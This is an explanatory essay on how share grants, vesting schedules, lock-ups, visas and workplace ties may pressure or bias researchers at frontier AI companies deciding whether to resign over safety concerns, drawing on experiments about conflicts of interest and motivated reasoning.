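# How pay, shares, visas and friendships affect AI researchers' decisions to quit

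## How researchers at AI companies are paid, and what leaving costs them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They pay their researchers a salary plus shares that the researchers earn gradually by staying. In recent years a number of these researchers have resigned because they thought their employer was taking unacceptable risks with the technology, while others have voiced much the same doubts and stayed. Money, work visas and friendships with colleagues may each explain part of that difference. They may also change what researchers believe about their employer, so that they never seriously consider resigning.

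In an invented case, a researcher joined one of these companies thirty months ago. The company promised her 48,000 shares, which she earns at 1,000 a month over four years. She has recently come to think the company releases models before its safety staff have finished testing them. She has told her manager, and nothing has changed. If she resigns today, she keeps 30,000 shares, worth $3 million at $100 each, and gives up 18,000, worth $1.8 million. If she waits a month, she gives up $100,000 less. Her cost of leaving is everything she gives up by quitting now: shares, pay, legal status and relationships. Of these, the shares are the easiest to count.

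### What the pay package contains

OpenAI advertises salaries of more than $500,000 a year for some technical roles, according to Mint. Bonuses come on top, sometimes yearly and sometimes as a single payment to people the company especially wants to keep.

For many researchers the share grant matters more than either. A company can grant stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a price the company fixes on the day of the grant (the exercise price), so an option with an exercise price of $3 is worth about $77 when the share sells for $80. A restricted stock unit is a promise of the share itself, with nothing to pay. Both cover a fixed number of shares, which is why the sums can become so large. If the share price triples after a researcher signs, the value of what she would forfeit by quitting triples too.

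Employees come to own the promised shares through vesting, on dates set by a vesting schedule. They normally keep vested shares when they leave, but lose any that haven't vested. Researchers' contracts rarely become public, but the terms for Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, did when the company filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, he received 14 million options on joining in 2024. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years. At the end of 2025, twenty months into the 48-month schedule, about 8.2 million options (28/48 of the grant) had not yet vested. An executive's grant is far bigger than most, but the schedule is a common one.

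Private companies often add a second condition to stock units. At Anthropic, most units required both four years of service and a stock-market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. None of these units could vest until the company listed in November 2026, and now only the service condition remains.

A vesting cliff is the minimum time an employee must work before any shares vest, traditionally twelve months, after which the first 25% vest at once. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* calls the cliff a retention mechanism that start-ups have used for decades. With a one-year cliff, the invented researcher would have left with no shares after eleven months and with 12,000 after twelve. The twelfth month would have been worth $1.2 million to her, twelve times the value of an ordinary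 month. A new recruit who sees something alarming a few months before the cliff therefore has a strong reason to stay until it passes.

Some AI companies have dropped the cliff. OpenAI cut it from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending it, and xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The stated purpose was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). Carta offers a more commercial explanation, that missing out on a sought-after recruit costs the company more than having one leave after six months with a good deal of money. Despite the Bloomberg headline, OpenAI ended only the cliff. New staff begin to earn shares at once, but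 they still earn them over time and lose the unearned remainder if they leave.

Companies commonly give staff new shares every year or so, and each grant vests on its own schedule. In February 2026 Rao received more options and 1.9 million stock units, with the stock units subject to his continued employment, according to a second Financial Express article, also headed *Anthropic IPO*. Suppose the invented researcher received another 24,000 shares after her first year, again vesting over four years. Eighteen months later, 15,000 of those are unvested, so if she resigned she would lose 33,000 shares instead of 18,000. To leave without losing any, she would have to stay until the end of her fifth year instead of her fourth.

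If the company makes a new grant every year, she will always have unvested shares to lose by leaving. Suppose each grant is G shares and vests evenly over four years. Once she has received four grants, her unvested total is G × (1 + ¾ + ½ + ¼), or 2.5G, just after a new grant and 1.5G just before the next one. From then on, she always has at least a year and a half's worth of grants to lose. People sometimes talk of staying "until my shares vest", but on this kind of schedule that doesn't give a definite date.

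### Turning shares into money

Employees of private companies often can't sell their shares on an open market, so companies arrange tender offers, in which employees may sell some of their shares to investors. A company can also buy the shares back itself, which is much the same for the employee. The company sets the terms. OpenAI made people wait two years before they could sell, Mint reported, and one of its sales brought some staff tens of millions of dollars each. Anthropic's 2025 buyback was open to current and former staff with at least two years at the company, who could sell up to 20% of their holdings, capped at $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Former employees could also sell in Anthropic's tender offer of April 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could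 Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

So resigning did not in itself shut people out of these sales, but the two-year rule could. Someone who had quit Anthropic after eighteen months would have kept her vested shares but, on those terms, could not have sold any in the 2025 buyback. Anyone who leaves also has to trust that the company will keep inviting former staff to sell.

A stock-market listing removes that dependence after a delay. In a lock-up, insiders agree not to sell, or to sell only part of what they hold, for a period after the listing. Under Anthropic's staged lock-up, eligible staff could sell up to 10% on the first trading day and may sell another 35% after the company's annual results for 2026, according to International Business Times UK. From then on, most employees must sell through written plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance,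 according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. American rules require at least thirty days between the plan and the sale, and Anthropic requires sixty for many staff.

Share prices can move a long way during such a wait. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall of about a fifth, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Researchers who hold the shares face this risk whether they quit or stay, because the lock-up covers both former and current employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Someone who quits during the lock-up faces much the same wait as someone who stays.

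### What a leaver keeps and what a leaver loses

| Part of the package | What happens if the researcher resigns today |
|---|---|
| Salary | Payments stop; she keeps what she has received |
| Bonus | She usually keeps money already paid, unless her contract obliges her to repay it on leaving early; she loses instalments still to come |
| Vested shares | She normally keeps them |
| Vested options | She keeps the right to buy, but often only until a deadline |
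| Unvested shares and options | She loses them |
| Any grant still before its cliff | She loses all of it |
| Further grants | She loses the prospect of receiving them |
| Vested shares under a lock-up | She keeps them and sells when the lock-up allows |

Employees who leave an American start-up commonly have ninety days to exercise their vested options, although some companies allow longer. They must find the money to buy the shares and often to pay tax, possibly before they can sell any. Employees with large vested holdings and little cash may therefore feel that they cannot afford to leave, even though on paper they lose nothing.

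Researchers usually lose their unvested shares whether they resign or are dismissed, so those who stay and complain loudly may also put their shares at risk. Senior executives can negotiate exceptions. Financial Express reported that Rao's contract provides for some extra vesting if Anthropic dismisses him without cause or if he leaves for "good reason". In such contracts, "good reason" usually means something like a pay cut or a demotion, so a disagreement about safety probably would not qualify.

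Press figures tend to combine vested and unvested shares. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* calculates that, at the listing price of $83 a share, the company's outstanding options and stock units came to nearly $44 million per employee, though it warns that this is only an average. An average employee would not lose that amount by quitting, because about half of the options by value had vested by the end of June 2026, according to prospectus figures reported by International Business Times UK. The stock units had not met their service condition when the company listed. Together, roughly two-thirds of the shares were still unvested, but even that estimate would be misleading for most individuals. Anthropic grew from about 940 staff at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, so at least four in five had been there for less than two years. On a four-year schedule,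 they had earned less than half of their first grant, and their grants were probably much smaller than those of the early staff, which raise the average.

The cost of leaving also depends on where the researcher goes next. If she moves to a rival, she may lose very little, because companies competing for the same few people often offer new shares to replace the ones a recruit forfeits. Leaving tends to cost the most for researchers who have concluded that the whole industry is behaving recklessly, because they won't want to join a rival, and a university, charity or government department will pay them a fraction of their present salary.

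Quitting can affect more than a researcher's pay and shares. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on her employer may have to find a new sponsor quickly or leave the country. Many researchers have close friends or a partner at the company, who may see a resignation in protest as an accusation. A departing employee may also face a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a former employer. Until 2024, OpenAI backed these agreements by threatening to take away vested equity, which departing employees normally keep.

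### Pressure and bias

All of these losses could keep a worried researcher in her job. They could act as a pressure, by giving her more to lose if she leaves, or as a bias, by changing her view of whether leaving is warranted.

Suppose a researcher believes she should quit if the chance that her employer is acting recklessly is above 50%, and with nothing at stake she would put that chance at 60%. She also has a mortgage and $1.8 million in unvested shares. If the money only puts pressure on her, she still estimates 60% but stays, knowing that the money is the reason. If it biases her judgment, she estimates 30% from the same evidence, stays with a clear conscience, and would sincerely tell a friend that the money had nothing to do with it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means reaching the conclusion one would like to be true while believing that one is weighing the evidence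 fairly.

A researcher can rationally count the loss of her income as a reason to stay, because the loss is real. She may also have good reasons to stay that have nothing to do with her own interests, such as the chance to improve the company's safety work from inside.

A researcher can also be biased when she is under very little pressure. Once her shares have vested, she keeps them whether she stays or goes, and the money may even make it easier to leave. But their value still depends on the company doing well. This gives her a conflict of interest, because she has a personal stake in a matter she is supposed to judge impartially, and resigning does not end it. A former employee who cannot yet sell her shares because of a lock-up stands to lose money if her public criticism brings the price down.

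The two are hard to tell apart from the outside. The researcher who says 60% and the one who says 30% both stay in their jobs, so counting resignations doesn't distinguish them. To detect bias, one has to compare what people believe with what they would have believed without the stake, and nobody can observe the latter directly in a single person. Asking her is of limited help, since by the definition above she would not know she was biased.

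Researchers have modeled how a stake might bias judgment, and have run laboratory experiments that pay some participants, but not others, to reach a particular conclusion. Field studies have examined share grants, staff turnover and the reporting of misconduct in ordinary companies, and others have followed workers whose visas limit their movement between jobs. Little of this evidence comes from AI companies. For those, the sources are prospectuses, press accounts of share sales, explanations from a few people who left, and the testimony of current and former staff about their own motives.

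## How a personal stake can distort a decision to quit

Tom, a second invented researcher, joins a frontier AI company with a $2 million share grant that vests evenly over 16 quarters, or $125,000 a quarter at the share price on the day he joins. The price rises fivefold in his first year and then holds steady, so the shares vesting in each of the remaining 12 quarters are worth $625,000. If he resigns at the end of that first year, he forgoes $7.5 million. His next job, at a charity, would also pay $200,000 a year less, or $600,000 over the three years left on the grant. Leaving aside friends and visas, quitting would cost him $8.1 million.

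Tom has begun to suspect that the company is doing serious harm. Suppose he should leave if

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the company is doing harm, and C is the cost of leaving. H is the dollar value to the researcher of taking no part in that harm for the next three years, minus the value of any good he could do by staying. Anyone who stays for the money, or leaves in spite of it, has made a comparison like this, though a dollar figure for H may look crude.

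Say H is $15 million. If Tom puts p at 60%, p × H is $9 million, which is more than the $8.1 million he would forgo, so he should quit. His break-even point is 54%. At the original share price he would have forgone only $2.1 million, and his break-even point would have been 14%.

Only the share price changed between those two calculations, not the company's conduct. Yet a man who puts p at 40% should leave at the old price and stay at the new one, because the new price raises C, the cost of quitting. Tom isn't deceiving himself, though someone might think less of him for not having a higher H.

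### Why next quarter always looks better

For each quarter Tom delays resigning, he receives $675,000 ($625,000 in shares and $50,000 in salary). His cost of leaving falls by the same amount, from $8.1 million now to about $7.4 million next quarter. If he considers only that figure, he will always have a reason to wait, because leaving later always costs him less.

Spread over twelve quarters, H comes to $1.25 million a quarter, so at 60% each extra quarter costs Tom $750,000 by his own valuation. That is more than the $675,000 he saves by waiting, and the same is true in every quarter, so if he should leave at all, he should leave now. *Procrastination Talk* (2014), a set of lecture slides, gives the general rule that, for people who plan consistently, anything worth doing next month is even more worth doing today, other things equal.

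Many people don't plan consistently. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) models people who give the present extra weight over all later times. Suppose Tom counts anything in the future at 80% of its value. His next shares arrive within days, while his regret about the harm comes later, so he weighs $675,000 in shares against 80% of $750,000 in regret, which is $600,000, and he waits. When he thinks about next quarter, both the shares and the regret lie in the future, so he discounts them equally and leaving looks better. He sincerely intends to resign next quarter, but when it arrives he makes the same comparison and waits again.

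If Tom keeps postponing until the grant runs out, he loses $75,000 a quarter by his own longer-term valuation, or $900,000 in all. *Procrastination and Obedience* (Akerlof, 1991) describes this kind of case, in which each decision in a series brings only a small loss but the losses add up to a large one. Postponement doesn't change p, H or C in the inequality. It reduces the weight Tom gives to the left-hand side, but only for whichever quarter he is in.

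Tom will keep delaying only if he also fails to foresee that he will. If he foresaw it, he would see that his choice was between leaving now and staying to the end, and with these numbers he would accept a delay of two quarters at most. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that people who know their weakness but underestimate it can still procrastinate badly in some circumstances.

They also show that an attractive extra option can stop people from doing anything. Tom could resign quietly today, but he would rather first line up a safety job and write a carefully argued public letter. He chooses between these plans by their long-run benefit, but whether he acts depends on how the effort required now compares with the cost of a short delay. The ambitious resignation takes more effort, so he keeps putting it off. He doesn't resign quietly either, though he might have if that had been his only option.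 People tend to make ambitious plans for important goals, so the importance of resigning doesn't guarantee that he will act promptly and may even slow him down.

A researcher may have good reason to delay quitting, such as wanting to read an outside audit of the company that is due in March. But they should be able to say now what they will do if the audit is bad and what they will do if it is clean. If they can't, they are probably just waiting for their next shares to vest.

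### When the estimate itself moves

Motivated reasoning, the actual bias, distorts a person's estimate of p. If it lowers Tom's estimate from 60% to 30%, the left-hand side falls from $9 million to $4.5 million, and he stays. Checking his arithmetic would not reveal the bias, because the arithmetic is correct.

Economists explain this by supposing that people value some beliefs for their own sake. In Bénabou and Tirole's *Mindful Economics* (2016), a person receives some news, lives for a while with what he has come to believe, then learns the truth and faces the consequences. Accepting bad news helps him make better decisions but leaves him living with grim prospects, while playing it down makes his life easier until he learns the truth. The more he has at stake, the more he gains from playing it down. Bénabou and Tirole call the resulting beliefs stakes-dependent, and experimenters have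 produced them by giving people stakes at random.

Tom could manage this in several ways. He might not open the company's report on a safety incident, which Bénabou and Tirole call strategic ignorance. He might read it but dismiss the failures as early problems that will pass, which they call reality denial. Or he might turn down a chance to sell shares in a tender offer and later remember that choice as a sign that he had confidence in the company, based on his inside knowledge. They call this self-signalling, which means treating one's own choices as if they were impartial evidence.

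People form such beliefs more easily when being wrong does them little harm. One researcher's resignation seldom changes what a company does, and most of any harm would fall on other people, so Tom loses little by being wrong about p. His intelligence may not protect him. Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Kahan and colleagues, which found that the people who did best on tests of reasoning and numeracy were less prone to self-serving errors on neutral questions, but more prone to them on climate change and gun control. Those questions involve political loyalty rather than money, so the parallel with Tom is loose.

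In a theory by Akerlof and Dickens, as summarised in FEE's *Cognitive Dissonance Explains Certain Economic Behaviors*, workers take hazardous jobs for the higher wages, then persuade themselves that the jobs are safe and don't buy the available safety equipment. But according to *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984), actual workers in riskier industries did perceive more risk, and they seemed to learn about the dangers on the job and quit if the wage didn't make up for them. Chemical workers can learn from their own injuries and those of their workmates, but AI researchers who fear a rare disaster, or harm to strangers, get much less of that kind of correction.

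The stake can also distort Tom's judgment of H. He may tell himself that someone less careful would replace him, or that he can do more good from inside. Because either could be true, someone who wants to stay can easily use them to justify staying.

A personal stake can also distort a highly principled person's decision. Suppose Tom would give up $100 million to avoid taking part in real harm. His break-even point is then about an 8% chance of harm, and he would be ashamed to stay for the money if his estimate were higher. But the money could still keep him there by biasing his estimate down to 5%.

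After a year, Tom has $2.5 million in vested shares. These aren't part of C if he leaves quietly, but if he publicly explains why he left and the company's value falls by 10%, he loses $250,000. The shares can also keep biasing p until he sells them, even after he resigns.

Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is the standard warning about holding an employer's shares. According to *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013), its employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved their money out, although they could have done so at almost any point. Misplaced faith in the company would explain that, but so would the ordinary tendency to leave a pension alone.

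### How a whole company can share the same denial

Tom's colleagues influence his view of the company. Bénabou's paper models how colleagues affect one another's willingness to face bad news, even when they all see the same news and nobody silences anyone.

Everyone in the model works on a joint project and either presses on or stops. Apart from the cost of his own effort, each person's payoff is

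θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

where θ is the value of the project, and 1 − α is the share of a person's fortunes that depends on what his colleagues do. Suppose θ is +1 if the project is sound and −1 if it is dangerous, and 1 − α is 0.6. Now bad news arrives. If Tom's colleagues take it seriously, everyone stops and the payoff is zero, so he has nothing to dread in facing the truth. If they ignore it and press on, then facing the truth means expecting a loss of 0.6 that he can't prevent. Denial spares him that dread for a while. But if he gives in and presses on too, he adds to the loss that his colleagues would have to face, and so makes denial more attractive to them.

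Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. It applies only when other people's overconfidence does harm. If the project were still worth something to everyone after the bad news, Tom would benefit if his colleagues pressed on regardless. That would make the news easier to accept, and denial would tend to limit itself.

With a harmful project, a firm can settle into either of two stable patterns, one in which everybody faces the facts and one in which nobody does. Both are possible if

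(1 − q) × (θ if sound − θ if dangerous) < (1 − α) × (−θ if dangerous)

where q is the probability, before any news, that the project is sound. If q is 80%, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, and the right-hand side is 0.6, so the condition holds. People must also care about hope and dread to an intermediate degree, since those who care very little face the facts anyway and those who care a great deal never do. If colleagues determined only 30% of each person's fortunes, the right-hand side would be 0.3, and the two patterns could not both be stable.

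A person's salary depends largely on their own work, while the value of their shares depends on what everyone in the company does. A large share grant therefore raises 1 − α, the weight of other people's actions in that person's payoff. Bénabou shows that collective denial becomes more likely as a group's members have more at stake in the common outcome. For some values in his model, a person who would never deceive themselves alone always does so in a group.

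He also lists the kinds of enterprise most at risk. One is a business built on new and complex technology that is usually profitable but carries a small chance of disaster, which describes a frontier AI company fairly well. Another is a group whose members have few ways out. This fits AI researchers less well, because they can usually find other work. But Bénabou includes large public problems that no individual can escape, such as global warming, and a researcher who fears a worldwide catastrophe from AI can't escape it by changing jobs.

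Beliefs also spread from managers to workers. A worker can lose his livelihood through a manager's mistakes, while a worker's mistakes do the manager little harm, so in the model the worker's willingness to face facts follows the manager's far more than the reverse. A chief executive who brushes off warnings may therefore spread denial without giving any instructions. Dissenters get a poor hearing because people who have talked themselves into hope don't want to lose it. Worse news can bring a deluded group back to reality, but where members' fates are closely tied, it can also push a realistic group into delusion.

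None of this establishes that any AI company is in denial. In the model, the same people on the same pay can end up in denial or not, so large grants make denial more likely but not certain. Bénabou acknowledged that no one had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm, and he relied on official inquiries and case studies, such as those of NASA's space shuttle accidents. His best statistical evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues' study of the American housing bubble. Mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation were more likely to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell as prices fell, than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. The managers were risking their own money, so they probably believed what they were telling their clients.

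Staff at AI companies often talk openly about the technology's dangers, so a shared delusion among them would more likely be about their employer. They might agree that AI could be catastrophic and still overrate how carefully their company handles it.

### Pressures towards leaving

Other pressures push people to quit. If Tom can sell his $2.5 million of vested shares, the $7.5 million he would forgo may matter less to him than it would to someone with nothing saved. That effectively lowers C without distorting his decision. A rival's offer also lowers C, but it gives him a motive to think badly of his current employer, because leaving on principle sounds better than leaving for more money. His p may then rise without any new evidence.

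Someone who resigns in protest can also win approval, and sometimes a job, from the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, charities and writers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. If A is the value of that approval to Tom, he leaves if p × H + A > C. Few people would admit to themselves that they were resigning for approval, so it may, like the grant, affect the decision mainly by changing p.

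Motivated beliefs can go in either direction. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a successful student who tells himself that his past exams were easy, to motivate himself to work for the next one. They also argue that people choose some actions partly to prove to themselves what sort of person they are. The more a researcher gives up by resigning, the better the proof. The sacrifice also impresses other people. It is hard to attribute a warning to greed when it comes from someone like Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares vested. But giving up the money is much better evidence that a person is sincere than that his estimate of the risk is right.

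Someone who wants to look principled may also undervalue what he could do by staying. Hirschman (1970) argued in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* that protest inside an organisation weakens when its most valuable members leave. If Tom ignores that loss, he overstates H.

For a researcher in Tom's position, the pull to stay is probably much stronger than the pull to leave. If he puts p at 30%, approval would have to be worth $3.6 million to him to change his decision. For an early employee who has sold most of her shares and has few left to vest, C is small, and a modest wish for approval could be enough to change hers.

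### Two checks

The simplest check is for Tom to ask whether, knowing what he knows now, he would accept his present job if the company offered it to him today for the next three years on the same terms. If he puts p at 60%, he should turn it down, since $9 million is more than $8.1 million. If he would turn it down but hasn't resigned, he may well be putting off the decision.

Asking whether he would accept the job now also sets aside Tom's need to justify having joined. Hirschman wrote of emigrants who had sacrificed so much to reach a new country that they felt compelled to like it, and put off admitting any doubts. A researcher who gave up an academic career to join an AI company may feel much the same. Still, Tom could have good reasons to stay in a job he wouldn't accept now. He may have gained influence over the company's safety policy that a newcomer wouldn't have, or his visa may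 depend on the job.

The other check is to ask, "Would I judge the same without the grant?" The question should be about p, so Tom should ask what probability he would give to the company doing harm if it had paid him only a salary. If the answer is 60% and his present estimate is 30%, the stake has probably moved his judgment. Asking whether he would still be working there without the grant is less useful. The answer is almost certainly no, because leaving would cost him only $600,000 and he should go at any p above 4%. That shows how the $7.5 million affects his decision to stay, but not whether it affects his estimate of p. He can also test the pressures towards leaving, by asking what he would think if no rival had made an offer and nobody would ever learn why he had left.

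Both checks rely on Tom's own judgment, which may already be distorted. Bénabou and Tirole point out that even people who know they tend to dismiss bad news, and allow for it, can't fully reconstruct what they dismissed. Tom would do better to write down early, ideally before the share price takes off, what he would expect to see if the company were behaving recklessly. He could also show the evidence to someone with no shares and compare estimates. But an outsider will lack much of what Tom knows, and a colleague who knows as much probably owns shares too.

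## Experiments on money and self-serving judgment

A researcher paid partly in shares can't find out what they would think of their company if it had paid them only a salary. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving many people the same evidence, randomly assigning who gains from which conclusion, and comparing their judgments. If the groups' judgments differ by more than chance would explain, the stake caused the difference.

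### Learning one's side before reading the evidence

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of people bargained as plaintiff and defendant over a legal claim arising from a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Some learned their side before reading the case materials and others only afterwards. Pairs who knew their sides first settled less often. Babcock and colleagues argue that people who already know their side read the case in its favour, so the plaintiff and defendant end up too far apart on what is owed to reach a settlement.

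Two later papers count against another possible explanation for failed settlements, that people who know their side early have longer to plan a hard line. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed their own and their co-authors' experiments and traced the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence. They also reported that bargainers settled more often after procedures designed to correct the bias, which would be odd if the problem were only tactical. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the original experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

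Money biases judgment in much the same way as taking a side does. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned which investment paid the commission before they evaluated the two, while others learned it only after evaluating them privately. Both groups knew about the commission when they gave their advice, but those who had learned of it first gave more biased advice. They had also come to see the investments themselves differently.

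Gneezy and colleagues found that advisers were still biased toward the investment that paid them a commission when they had only a thin justification for recommending it, but the bias went away when they had none. So the advisers wanted the commission, but they also wanted to keep thinking of themselves as honest.

### A commission of fifteen cents

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, extended this research online with more than 9,000 people as advisers. Product A had a 60% chance of paying a client $2. Product B was equally likely to be good, with an 80% chance of paying $2, or bad, with a 40% chance. Each adviser saw the result of one random draw from product B and earned a 15-cent commission for recommending whichever product the experimenters had picked. If the draw came up $0 and the commission was on B, the adviser had a conflict of interest,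 because after that draw B was worth $1.00 to the client on average and A was worth $1.20.

In the first experiment, 299 advisers saw the commission and the draw in random order. Among the 213 for whom the two conflicted, 79% of those who saw the commission first recommended the commissioned product, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. When the two did not conflict, the order made no detectable difference. In a further test, advisers who saw both on one screen behaved like those who saw the commission first. People seem to be less biased only when they take in the evidence before they know what they would like it to show.

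Even with the better order, 62% of people still went with the commission. Some of them just liked A, which 16% recommended even when both the draw and the commission favoured B, but that probably isn't enough to explain a figure as high as 62%.

In the main experiment, the advisers could say whether they wanted to see the commission or the evidence first. When the choice was free, 55% of the general online sample asked to see the commission first, as did 45% of 712 people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. When one of the orders cost 5 cents, a third of the commission, 41% paid to see the commission first and 30% paid to see the evidence first. Among those who chose the evidence first at no cost, about half of the professionals and 41% of the general sample said they wanted to limit their own bias.

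The experimenters sometimes overruled these choices at random, which let them separate the effect of the order from the character of the people who chose it. Advisers who wanted to see the commission first were about 10 percentage points more likely to recommend the commissioned product when they were allowed to. Advisers who wanted to see the evidence first were 9 points less likely to recommend it when they were allowed to. When both groups got their preferred order, their recommendation rates were 19.5 points apart. Roughly half of that gap came from the order of the information, and the other half came from more selfish people tending to want to know their commission first.

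The commission changed advisers' beliefs surprisingly little. A $0 draw should raise the chance that B is the bad product from 50% to 75%. Advisers moved much less than that whatever their commission, and slightly less again when the news was unwelcome because their commission was on B. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia estimate that an unwelcome $0 draw left advisers only about two to four percentage points less convinced that B was bad than a welcome one did. On average, advisers still thought B was the worse product, yet most of those with a commission on B recommended it. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the 15 cents acted more as a pressure on advisers' recommendations than as a bias in their beliefs. But some advisers may have changed their minds a great deal while others did not change them at all, and the study didn't ask whether advisers had persuaded themselves that the recommendation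 was ethical.

### Paying people to be right

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found much larger shifts in private opinion. They recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same packet about a company called E-Settle, and the buyer and seller then negotiated its price with their agents' help.

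Each agent also wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. The instructions were to be as impartial as possible, and an agent earned an extra $3 if the figure fell within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of eight professors. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents had nothing to gain by distorting these figures, so they presumably believed them.

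The agents suspected only a small bias in themselves. Buyers' agents estimated that their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a follow-up, agents could bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. Of all the agents, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were that close.

Paying for accuracy did not remove the bias. It may have reduced it, but the experiment could not test this because every agent could earn the $3, which left no unpaid group for comparison. The $3 was also a small incentive to think hard.

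The agents' private valuations did not differ significantly with how they were paid. Some earned a flat $9 whatever price their client got, some earned more as the client's price improved, and some hoped for up to $10 of future business that the client could award them. Even the flat-fee agents were biased. But with only 56 agents spread over six combinations of side and pay, the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large difference. Moore and colleagues suggest a reason why money might matter less than allegiance. An agent who argues a case for money can attribute her arguments to the pay and keep her own beliefs, whereas one who argues out of loyalty lacks that explanation, so she brings her beliefs into line with what she said.

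If they are right, a researcher's attachment to her team could distort her estimate more than her shares do. The follow-up, with another 112 people, was meant to test this. Every agent earned a flat $9, but some never met their client, some sat next to the client and only exchanged papers, and some first spent a few minutes chatting about home towns and hobbies. The sellers' agents again gave much higher estimates than the buyers' agents, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Closeness to the client made no significant difference, although the agents who never met theirs seemed somewhat less biased. A few minutes' conversation is a poor substitute for years of working together, so we can learn little about friendship from this result.

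Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. The auditors read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The auditors' level of experience made no difference.

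The auditors had no stake in the answer, and they had reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form told them that the study was about auditor independence and bias. Some auditors judged the company's accounts before making their own valuation and others did so afterward, but the order made no difference. This doesn't contradict the other experiments, because all the auditors knew whom they were working for before they answered either question.

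### Declaring the interest

People who know they have a stake often disclose it. A researcher might tell a friend that the company is handling its risks well, but add that she owns shares in it, so he should treat her view with some skepticism.

A friend who gets advice from a researcher with a financial stake probably won't discount it enough. In experiments reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people did not discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest as much as they should have, even when the adviser had disclosed the conflict. Advisers also gave worse advice after disclosing. The paper suggests two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and they may feel entitled to push their own interest once they have given fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports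 further studies of these two mechanisms and of when disclosure backfires.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and social norms soften the perverse effects of disclosure in some laboratory studies. They give these results little weight because disclosure tends to work best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. That objection is fair in the case of AI researchers, since the friend in the example isn't lying and doesn't think she is. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran an experiment in which advisers with a reputation to protect told clients about the value of jars of coins. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. An AI researcher whose friends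 ask about her employer also has a reputation to lose with them, but it may be years before anyone can tell whether she was right.

These experiments concern advice to other people. A researcher deciding whether to resign is advising herself, so she has no listener to mislead strategically. She could still feel that she has dealt with her bias by admitting that she might have one. She may also correct too little for it, since Moore and colleagues' agents admitted to some bias but greatly underestimated it.

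### From fifteen cents to several million dollars

An AI researcher learns nearly everything she knows about her employer's conduct after she knows what she stands to gain. She signs for the shares before she reads the incident reports, sees a rushed release or argues with her manager. In the experiments, people were more biased when they saw their commission before the evidence. Anything she concluded before she applied may therefore be more reliable than what she has concluded since, although by the time she had an offer she was already in the position of someone who had seen the commission first.

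A researcher judging whether her AI company is reckless also has far more room for excuses than an adviser choosing between two investments, because there is no agreed test for recklessness. She can tell herself that the competitors are worse, that the safety staff found the problem in the end, or that the critics don't know what she knows, and any of these might be true. Gneezy and colleagues found that advisers stayed honest when they had no justification available, so I would expect money to bias her judgment more than it biased theirs in the laboratory.

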